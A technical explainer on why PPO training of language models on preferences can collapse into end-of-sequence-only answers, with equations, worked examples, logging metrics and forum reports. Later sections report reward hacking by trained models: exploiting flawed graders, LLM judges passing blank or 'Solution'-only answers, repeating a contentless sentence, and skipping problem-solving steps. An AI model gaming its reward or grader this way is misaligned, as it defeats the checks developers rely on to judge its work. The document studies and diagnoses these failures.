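# Collapse to end-of-sequence tokens when PPO trains language models on preferences

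## How PPO trains a language model on preferences, and what the end-of-sequence token does

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Its vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which stands for no text and ends the answer as soon as the model emits it. In EOS collapse, a model that used to write normal answers starts to emit the EOS token immediately, or nothing but EOS tokens, for nearly every prompt, so the user sees an empty reply. The failure arises during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. The RLHF algorithm discussed here is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

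### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

RLHF has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate answers that people have written. OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts for this step. The later steps use two copies of the resulting model. Training continues to change one copy, called the policy, while the other, called the reference model, stays frozen for comparison.

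Demonstrations also teach the model when to stop. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an earlier OpenAI system that summarises Reddit posts, appending an EOS token to every human-written summary. After training on these summaries, the model should give EOS a high probability once a summary is complete and a very low one before the first word, because people don't write empty demonstrations.

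For the second step, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a better and a worse answer. The developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, the score, in place of a probability for each possible next token. Its loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

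Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. $R_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance.

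The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect it. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human demonstrations average 0, and Huang and colleagues do the same. Individual scores still vary a good deal around 0. On one Reddit post, the largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained scored the human summary at −1.66, the supervised model's summary at −3.42 and the PPO-trained model's at 2.87. Whether a score of −1 is good or bad therefore depends on the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

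The reward model computes a score at every token of an answer, but Huang and colleagues, like most people who train this way, keep only the score at the EOS token. The training loss applies only to that score, so training gives the earlier scores no meaning. In the answers they examined, the scores before EOS were almost always negative. In one summary from a small model, the scores ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at EOS.

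### Writing as a sequence of choices

The third step is reinforcement learning, which requires describing writing as a series of actions. Han and Hu (2026) give the usual description in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state $s_t$ is the prompt and all the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each action adds its token to the text, except EOS, which leads to an absorbing state where nothing further happens and the model receives no further reward.

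At every step, the policy spreads its probability over tens of thousands of possible actions, one for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as the code examples in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) show, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites another model with 32,000. Every action except the end-of-sequence token prolongs the episode, the reinforcement learning term for one complete run from prompt to ending.

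A policy that never picked EOS would generate tokens forever, so developers set a length limit. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) defines an episode as ending at either EOS or the limit, and *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same rule. In their summarisation work, Huang and colleagues set the limit at 53 tokens, the length of the longest human summary. An answer that reaches the limit without an EOS token has no valid score, so they give it a fixed score of −1, known as the missing-EOS penalty.

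Graphics processors handle many answers at once as a rectangular array, so the code fills out shorter answers with padding tokens, which stand for nothing. Huang and colleagues think the original OpenAI code sampled every position in every answer, even after an EOS, and then replaced everything after the first EOS with padding. With their own limit of 53 tokens, an empty answer would be one EOS token followed by 52 padding tokens. The training code has to leave those 52 positions out of its sums because the policy made no meaningful choice there.

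### The reward for each token

The reward model judges a whole answer, while PPO works token by token. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, gives the standard way of joining the two:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$ including EOS, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the chosen token. The whole score is added at the last token. The first term is the KL penalty, which applies at every token. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of the log ratio over the tokens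 that the policy emits is exactly that divergence.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues use 0.05, and Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the common range. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, in which the policy learns to produce strange text that scores well. The penalty on a single token can be positive or negative. When the policy picks a token to which it gives a lower probability than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative and the token earns a small bonus.

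### The critic, the advantage and the clip

The reward alone is not enough to tell whether a token was a good choice. For example, a score of 2 is low on a prompt where the policy usually earns 4. PPO therefore trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. Its output $V(s_t)$ predicts the total reward from state $s_t$ onward. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses, so its first predictions for unfinished text are not meaningful.

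The advantage of a token is the amount by which things turned out better than the critic predicted. The usual estimate comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who developed it for simulated robots that learn to walk:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

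The residual $\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction before the token with the reward for that token plus the prediction after it. Nothing is left to predict after the last token, so $V(s_{T+1})$ is 0. The advantage $A_t$ is the weighted sum of the residuals from token $t$ to the end, with weights that shrink at each step.

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a score that arrives 100 tokens from now would count for about 37% of its value, so a policy that expects positive scores would gain by finishing sooner. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma = 1$, which removes this effect, because the goal is to optimise the whole answer, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course. The decay $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage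 is the single residual $\delta_t$, which has little noise but includes the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ it is the reward that followed minus the prediction $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but correct on average even with a poor critic. The common choice is $\lambda = 0.95$.

PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and during these the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. To keep the movement small, PPO maximises

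$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar{\rho}_t A_t)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tokens, and $\bar{\rho}_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ as long as $\rho_t$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise it equals whichever of these two limits is nearer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. One with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Taking the minimum keeps the full correction in place when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction.

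In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clip or other restraint. However, the clip only slows change and doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. If a policy opens 1% of its answers with EOS and each batch raises this probability by 20%, it passes 50% after 22 batches. The main runs of Huang and colleagues use a million episodes in batches of 512, or almost 2,000 batches.

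### A four-token answer

In this example, the policy answers the prompt "Which city is the capital of France?" with "It is Paris" and then EOS, which makes four tokens if each word is one token. The constants $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ are those of Huang and colleagues and also the defaults in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source library. The reward model's score of 2.00, the log ratios and the critic's predictions are invented for the illustration.

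| $t$ | Token | Log ratio, policy to reference | Reward $r_t$ | Prediction $V(s_t)$ | Residual $\delta_t$ | Advantage $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 2 | is | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Paris | −0.2 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 4 | EOS | 0.6 | 1.97 | 1.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The first step is to compute the reward for each token. At "It" the log ratio is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the reward is −0.02. At "Paris" the log ratio is negative, so the reward is 0.01. At EOS the reward is the score of 2 minus a penalty of 0.03, or 1.97.

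Each token's residual is its reward plus the critic's prediction after the token, minus the prediction before it. For "Paris", the critic predicted 1.10 before the token and 1.60 after it, so the residual is 0.01 + 1.60 − 1.10 = 0.51. No prediction follows EOS, so its residual is 1.97 − 1.60 = 0.37.

PPO computes the advantages from the last token backwards. The advantage of EOS is just its residual, 0.37. "Paris" gets 0.51 + 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.86, "is" gets −0.10 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.72, and "It" gets 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.86. The token "is" has a negative residual because the critic's prediction dropped after it, but its advantage is positive because of the residuals of later tokens. Since all four advantages are positive, PPO will make each token more likely in its place, including EOS after "Paris". PPO also trains the critic, whose new target at each position is its old prediction plus the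 advantage. At the first token, this is 1.00 + 0.86 = 1.86.

### The same prompt, answered by EOS alone

Now suppose the policy answers the same prompt with EOS as its first token, so the episode has one step. If the policy gives EOS about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, the log ratio is 2.0 and the penalty is 0.10. If the reward model scores the empty answer at −1.00, the reward is −1.10. The critic still predicts 1.00, since its prediction depends only on the prompt. There is no later state, so the residual is −1.10 − 1.00 = −2.10, and the advantage is also −2.10.

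So PPO makes an opening EOS less likely, and the push is strong. In a longer answer the decay $\lambda$ weakens the link between the ending and the first choice. The residual at the last token of a 53-token answer enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. In a one-step episode the first token is also the last, and the reward model's verdict reaches it in full. That holds for a favourable verdict too. The advantage of an immediate EOS is positive whenever

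$$R_\phi(x, \text{EOS}) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{EOS} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{EOS} \mid x)} > V(x)$$

With the numbers above, any score over 1.10 would make the policy more likely to say nothing, even though it could do better by giving the four-token answer, which earned 2.00.

The KL penalty is a weaker safeguard against this collapse than it may appear. Suppose the reference model opens an answer with EOS once in a million times and the collapsed policy always does. The log ratio is then 13.8, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.69. This penalty applies only once per answer, because no tokens follow the EOS. Scores from the reward models of Huang and colleagues had standard deviations between about 1.4 and 1.9 on their validation data, so the total penalty for collapse is between a third and a half of a standard deviation.

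Almost anyone who compared an empty answer with a real attempt would prefer the attempt. A reward model that had learned this preference would give the empty answer a low score. The advantage would then be negative, as in the example, and each empty answer in a batch would make later ones less likely. The policy also hardly ever opens with EOS after supervised fine-tuning. EOS collapse is therefore puzzling, because the policy learns to give empty answers that almost nobody prefers.

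The inequality implies three possible causes of collapse. The reward model may score an empty answer well compared with the reward the policy gets for writing. The code may compute the rewards, the end of the episode or the padding incorrectly, so that PPO optimises something other than the formulas above. Or the critic's prediction may be too low, which could make the updates push the policy towards EOS when correctly calculated updates would not.

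## What the failure looks like and how well it is documented

The most direct measure of EOS collapse is the probability $p$ that the policy assigns to EOS as the first token of an answer, averaged over prompts. In a full collapse, $p$ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the length, entropy and scores of the answers change with it.

An empty answer counts as one token, the EOS itself. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are empty and the rest average 40 tokens, the mean length is $p + 40(1-p)$, which is 20.5 tokens at $p = 0.5$, 4.9 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.4 at $p = 0.99$. A mean of about 20 tokens could come from a batch where half the answers are empty or from one where every answer is half its former length, so distinguishing the two requires the individual lengths.

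Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it can reach 10.8 with GPT-2's vocabulary (using natural logarithms). At $p = 0.99$, the entropy of the first token's distribution is at most 0.16.

A collapsed policy also gets the same score each time a prompt repeats in a batch. Scores for different prompts can still differ, because the reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input. The whole batch gets the same reward only if the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, as with a simple formatting rule.

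How many empty answers a user sees depends on how the software picks tokens. Training samples them according to their probabilities, so at $p = 0.2$ about a fifth of the answers are empty. A chatbot that always takes the most probable token would return nothing for any prompt where EOS has a 20% chance of coming first and every other token has a lower chance. A partly collapsed policy can therefore look fully collapsed in a test that picks tokens this way.

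### What the TRL library logs

The PPO Trainer in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL builds on the work of Huang and colleagues. It logs 17 quantities, and the table lists the most relevant ones. The last column is inferred from the definitions, not recorded from a real collapse, and assumes that the code leaves padding out of its sums.

| Metric | What it measures | Expected change in EOS collapse |
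|---|---|---|
| `val/num_eos_tokens` | EOS tokens generated | Depends on whether sampling stops at the first EOS |
| `objective/entropy` | Negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, summed over each answer and then averaged | Falls towards 0 |
| `policy/entropy_avg` | Average entropy of the policy's choices during the updates | Falls towards 0 |
| `objective/kl` | Mean divergence from the reference model | Rises, then levels off near 14 if the reference model opens with EOS once in a million times |
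| `objective/scores` | Mean score from the reward model | Moves to the average score of an empty answer |
| `val/ratio` | Mean ratio of a token's new probability to its old one | Settles at 1 |
| `policy/clipfrac_avg` | Share of policy updates that the clip affects | Falls towards 0 |

The number of EOS tokens in a batch is an unreliable sign of collapse. Every finished answer contains an EOS token, so if sampling stops there, a batch of 512 good answers and a batch of 512 empty ones both contain 512 EOS tokens. If sampling continues to the length limit, as in the code of Huang and colleagues, a collapsed policy could produce up to 53 EOS tokens per answer, and the count would jump. Some scripts also use the EOS token for padding, including a GPT-2 script in an archive of TRL issue comments on Hugging Face, so a count that includes padding can be high in a healthy run.

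`objective/entropy` sums entropy over the tokens in an answer, so it falls when answers get shorter, even if the policy is no more certain of each token. At an average of 1 per token, for example, cutting answers from 30 tokens to 15 halves the metric. `policy/entropy_avg` doesn't have this problem. TRL doesn't log the mean answer length or the spread of scores, which are the clearest signs of collapse, so users have to add them.

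Several of the other metrics would look normal. Hugging Face advises that `val/ratio` should stay around 1, and once EOS has a probability of 0.99, no update can raise its ratio above 1.01. The divergence from the reference model would also level off. The mean score is more useful for finding the cause. If it rises as the answers disappear, the reward model probably scores empty answers higher than the policy's earlier ones. If it falls, the policy is moving towards EOS even though the reward model scores this lower, which suggests a problem in the code or the critic.

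Reading the model's answers is the most reliable way to detect the collapse. TRL prints sample answers ten times per training run by default, which is once every 100,000 episodes in a run of a million. The 22 batches in the earlier example of a rising EOS probability cover about 11,000 episodes, so the whole collapse could happen between two sets of samples.

The closest published figures come from *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on software bugs, apparently without a critic. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the answers shrank to about four tokens, but the training job kept running without an error.

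### Failures that resemble it

A policy can lose its variety and still write fluently. *Escaping Policy Contraction* measures this loss as the share of the supervised model's answers that keep a non-negligible probability after PPO. An empty answer can be identified by its length, but not by this share or by entropy, since both would also fall in EOS collapse. *Secrets of RLHF Part I* (2023) describes a "pattern collapse" in which PPO settles into fixed patterns of writing and the answers become uniformly longer, whereas EOS collapse makes them shorter. When answers keep getting longer, the suspected cause is usually a reward model that favours length.

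Other policies end in repeated or garbled text. In *Sokoban model response turned '!!!!!!!' after steps for training*, the user scris (2025) trained a small Qwen model on a box-pushing puzzle with an algorithm other than PPO. At step 63 the answers turned into strings of exclamation marks, and the score stayed at −5.5. In a January 2022 comment in the TRL archive, the user yananchen1989 described a similar failure with PPO, which they used to train GPT-2 with a classifier that rewarded text on a chosen topic, such as politics. After several rounds the model wrote repetitive snippets or nonsense, and adjusting the KL coefficient didn't help.

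*ECHO* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a model that converges on a single token. It trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of answers, without PPO. Within 504 steps, 89% of the probability that training had shifted went to one token, "textt", which the original model almost never used. Nearly every answer then repeated it. A model can therefore converge on a very unlikely token without PPO, and that token need not be EOS. An explanation of EOS collapse has to account for why the model converges on EOS rather than some other token.

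A policy may also stop producing the end-of-sequence token. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a Qwen model trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The reward was meant to encourage short answers, but the model filled its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers every time. Both the reward and its spread went flat less than 1% of the way through the data. A flat reward can therefore occur with the longest possible answers as well as the shortest.

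Empty answers can also appear without PPO. In the forum post *TRL - Fine tuned small model (facebook350m) yields many empty inferences*, a user trained a 350-million-parameter model to rephrase questions, using about 4,500 examples. Almost 30% of its outputs on the test questions were empty, and the post doesn't mention PPO. In *Training With EOS*, the user assafbk asked whether the developer of an instruction-tuned model had seen EOS at the beginning of the response. The reply was that such a model had not converged and needed more training. Running the supervised model on the same prompts is therefore a useful first check when empty answers appear after PPO. If that model returns the same share of empty answers, PPO did not create the problem.

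### First-hand reports from PPO runs

Six first-hand accounts of PPO training report something close to EOS collapse, but none describes a policy that answers nearly every prompt with EOS alone. Three describe answers getting shorter, and the other three report a collapse without describing the output. More cases may well exist, since the TRL archive alone holds about 11,800 comments from April 2020 to July 2025 and other RLHF libraries have their own issue trackers.

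The closest account is a comment from March 2023 in the Hugging Face archive. The user leoribeiro was training T5, a language model from Google, and found that it gradually learned to write shorter outputs when EOS could end an answer. In a second version, leoribeiro set the EOS number to −1, which matches no token, so every answer ran to the length limit. On the same input, the first version wrote one eight-word sentence, while the second wrote a rambling paragraph that broke off mid-sentence. leoribeiro considered the −1 setting undesirable because it made the text ungrammatical. leoribeiro didn't report the reward, the learning rate or the number of steps, and one short output isn't enough to tell whether the answers would eventually have shrunk to nothing. In October 2023 the user aliwalker reported the same problem when training a model to summarise very long texts, also without giving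 settings, and asked for a workaround, but the archived thread has no reply.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports planned experiments on tasks that required a long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The experiments used the $\lambda$ and the starting point for the critic that are usual in preference training. Validation results got worse as soon as training started, and the answers became much shorter. This is good evidence that ordinary PPO settings can shorten answers, but the tasks differ from preference training and the outputs did not shrink to just EOS.

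*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) studied training on preferences, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and a score of −10 for any answer without an EOS token. Training for up to three passes through the data gave no better results than one pass and occasionally collapsed entirely, so the final runs used a single pass. The paper doesn't describe the output of the collapsed runs, so we can't tell whether they produced empty answers, nonsense or something else.

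The forum post *Unstable PPO training* gives more diagnostic detail. It describes training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to answer questions from a given text, with rewards from a separate model that judged whether a passage answered a question. TRL reported an average probability ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion, when the threshold for skipping a batch was 10. It also warned of a KL divergence of −5,529.82. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* attributes such negative values to the way the training code generates text. Invalid numbers later appeared in the logs, and eventually the model could no longer generate text.

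The poster tried a different number format, a minimum answer length, an explicit EOS setting and a change to how many batches each update combined. None of these worked, and a lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The post doesn't include the step at which the run failed or a sample of the output. EOS collapse is an unlikely diagnosis, though, because a policy that always picks EOS still has valid probabilities and its ratios stay close to 1.

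The sixth and shortest account is an August 2024 comment in the Hugging Face archive. The user RylanSchaeffer wrote that entropy constantly collapsed in their PPO runs and asked whether there was a standard solution, but didn't specify the model, reward or settings. Low entropy is as consistent with repeated text or fluent, uniform answers as it is with EOS collapse.

These accounts can't show how common EOS collapse is. People post on issue trackers when training fails and have little reason to post when it works, and nobody has counted the PPO runs behind the complaints. The missing settings also make it hard to tell which difference between a failed run and a successful one mattered. Huang and colleagues, a rare exception, repeated their training with four random seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices) and included the failed runs alongside the successful ones.

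## The view that the reward favours ending at once

On this view, PPO optimises correctly and the fault is in the reward it maximises. An answer's total reward is its score minus the KL penalties on its tokens. If a lone EOS has a higher total than any other answer, the optimal policy always emits EOS. This could happen because longer answers incur large penalties, because the reward model scores empty answers well, or both.

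### The cost of writing on

The KL penalty can give a single token a small bonus, but the average penalty over the tokens the policy might choose at a given point is never negative. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, while the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average under the policy is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. The average is 0 only when the two models agree exactly. A policy that has drifted from the reference model therefore incurs an expected penalty at every further token, and only EOS stops these penalties.

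In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) make this argument about PPO training for mathematical reasoning. They write the expected total reward as the average score minus β times the sum of the divergences at each step. Since no term in that sum can be negative, they conclude that the penalty lowers the reward for longer answers and could keep a model from learning to reason at length.

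If every token had a divergence of 0.19, as in the two-token example, a 100-token answer would incur a penalty of 0.96 at β = 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the collapsed policy in the earlier example. The empty answer would then have the higher total even if the reward model scored it 0.27 lower. Changing β scales both penalties equally, so in this example the empty answer has the smaller penalty whenever the alternative is longer than about 72 tokens, whatever the value of β.

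Longer answers incur a larger KL penalty once the policy has drifted from the reference model, but the penalty cannot start that drift. When training starts, the two models are identical, so an answer of any length incurs no penalty. A policy that has drifted can also reduce the penalty by moving back towards the reference model, which almost never begins an answer with EOS. The penalty therefore favours ending early only while the reward, or something else in the training, keeps the policy away from the reference model.

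### When an empty answer is optimal

The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution. For a single prompt $x$, with $\gamma = 1$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[R_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

$$\text{where}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

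The right-hand side comes from writing the score as $\beta \log e^{R_\phi/\beta}$ and moving it inside the logarithm. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1 and doesn't depend on the policy. The last sum is the divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$, which is at least 0, so the total is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. The optimal policy thus gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $e^{R_\phi/\beta}$. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same exponential form, token by token, for a related objective that rewards entropy instead of closeness to a reference model.

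Now let $q$ be the probability that the reference model opens with EOS, and let $R_0$ be the score of the empty answer. Its odds under the optimal policy are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{EOS}\mid x)}{1-\pi^*(\text{EOS}\mid x)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{(R_0-\tilde R)/\beta}, \qquad \tilde R = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}},\,y\neq\text{EOS}}\big[e^{R_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The empty answer has a probability above one half once $R_0$ exceeds $\tilde R$ by more than $\beta\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If $q$ is one in a million, this margin is 13.8β, or 0.69 at β = 0.05 and 2.76 at β = 0.2. The change is abrupt at β = 0.05, where a further 0.23 points of score raise the probability of the empty answer from 50% to 99%.

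The benchmark $\tilde R$ summarises the scores of the non-empty answers, but is much closer to the best score than to the average. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt score 3 and the rest score 1. The average is 1.02, while $\tilde R$ at β = 0.05 is 2.77. An empty answer would need a score of 3.46 to dominate the optimal policy, which is higher than the best non-empty answer's score. At β = 0.2 it would need 4.84.

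This condition is demanding, but it describes the result of unlimited training. Early in training, an empty answer only needs a reward above the critic's prediction, which is near the plain average of 1.02 if the critic is accurate.

PPO also has to sample an empty answer before it can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied the conditions under which reinforcement learning finds flaws in a language model that grades answers. In one of its experiments, the policy exploited a deliberately flawed grader after about 300 rewarded samples. The table applies that figure to empty answers, assuming that the policy keeps opening with EOS at the reference model's rate.

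| Reference model's chance of opening with EOS | Lead needed at β = 0.05 | Lead needed at β = 0.2 | Empty answers in a million episodes | Episodes before 300 empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 1 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 100 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The true number of episodes would be lower, because each rewarded sample makes the next one more likely, and 300 samples may not be the right figure for PPO with a preference reward model. Still, if the policy's initial probability of giving an empty answer is one in a million, a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. Under the reward explanation, a sudden jump to empty answers is therefore much more plausible when the supervised model already produces some. The collapse can also happen gradually. Answers that end after two sentences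 instead of three are common from the start, and if the reward favours them, later batches contain more short answers, which training can then shorten further.

### Adding up log-probabilities

Li and colleagues give a short proof that one kind of reward favours an early EOS. Their aim is to improve a model using only human or synthetic demonstrations, without any comparisons. They take a model that supervised fine-tuning has already trained and use its own log-probabilities as the reward for each token. The naive version of this objective is

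$$J_{\text{sum}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_1\mid s_1) + \dots + \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_T\mid s_T)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model. No probability exceeds 1, so every term is 0 or negative and each token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged.

The proof assumes that, in most of the states the policy visits, EOS is at least as probable under the supervised model as any other token. If the policy delays EOS, it adds a token whose log-probability is no higher than that of EOS and still incurs the penalty for an EOS later, so it does best by stopping immediately.

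The premise is a strong assumption. It holds at the end of a finished answer, where stopping is correct anyway, but it is far from true at the first token of a model that starts its answer with EOS one time in a million. The proof as it stands therefore doesn't explain empty answers.

The bias can survive without the premise, because the log-probability of one EOS is compared with the sum over the whole remaining answer. A 50-token answer with an average log-probability of −1.5 per token (a probability of 22%) sums to −75. An immediate EOS with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8, so the empty answer scores about 61 higher, even though EOS is far less likely than the other tokens. At −1.5 per token, the empty answer scores higher than any answer longer than nine tokens. A policy can also raise the sum by choosing more predictable words. At an average of −0.2 per token, a 50-token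 answer would total −10 and score higher than the empty one.

In preference training, the naive objective is only one of two parts of the KL term. The KL term in the reward for a token is $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The first part is the naive objective, with the reference model in place of the supervised one, and it favours short answers. The second part is positive whenever the policy is not certain of its token, and it cancels the first when the two models agree. The 50-token answer then incurs no penalty. A policy that always opens with EOS is certain of its token, so the second part is zero and the reference model's log probability of −13.8 gives a penalty of 13.8β. Ending at once has the smaller penalty only if the log ratios over the whole answer add up to more than 13.8, or about 0.28 per token for 50 tokens. In the models that Li and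 colleagues trained, the divergence fell rapidly with length, so later tokens would add little to the penalty and an early EOS would avoid little of it.

Li and colleagues also ran the naive objective on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to compare it with their own method. They used a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO that needs no critic, and a KL weight of only 0.00001. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, the resulting Llama model won 49.8% of its comparisons with the supervised model, and the Mistral model won 44.5%. A model that gave empty answers would have lost nearly all of them. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results to the bias towards early EOS, which may have done some harm. But the results are also evidence that a reward that in theory strongly favours ending at once need not make a model do so, at least at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and over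 one training run.

Summing rewards has caused more trouble with process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one to train models on mathematics. In one example from their training, the first three steps only discussed the problem and earned about 2.7 in total, while the six steps that tried to solve it summed to −0.17. Stopping after the discussion would have earned more, and the model did learn to discuss problems without solving them. They list "extremely few steps (0 step)" as a separate kind of reward hacking, though an answer with no steps may still contain text. Usual preference training gives one score per answer, so only the KL penalties add up across the answer in this way.

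### Scores for empty and nearly empty text

The stronger version of the reward explanation concerns the score that the reward model gives to a response consisting only of an EOS token. Reward models are trained on comparisons between real attempts at an answer, not empty responses, so the training loss never involves that score. It is an extrapolation and could take any value.

The closest measurements concern language models that act as judges. The collapse of a training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to notice that such judges can reward answers that contain no solution, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and labelled the response correct or incorrect. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The answers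 still had text before the EOS token, but it consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

They then tested a range of judges on ten strings with no content, including a single blank space. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted the blank space as correct 76.8% of the time, the Qwen judge 49.7%, GPT-4o 9.4%, and Claude 4 never. Training a model specifically for judging didn't always help, as one such model accepted the blank space for 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark.

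Other studies have found that different kinds of reward can also give credit for missing content. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using a judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. The judge gave high marks on some criteria even when the required information was entirely absent, and the training reward rose while a separate panel of evaluators found that the answers were getting worse. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a policy trained against a process reward model ended up giving the same reply every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model penalised wrong steps but did not reward progress, so a sentence with no mathematical content avoided a penalty. The policy was trained with GRPO, which has no critic, so a faulty critic can't be the cause.

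A reward can also favour short output if long output earns nothing. *What Broke & Why* reports a collapse to four-token answers and attributes it to a task that the model could hardly ever complete. Almost every attempt to fix a bug earned 0, so a near-empty answer usually scored no worse than a serious attempt, and successes were too rare to guide the training.

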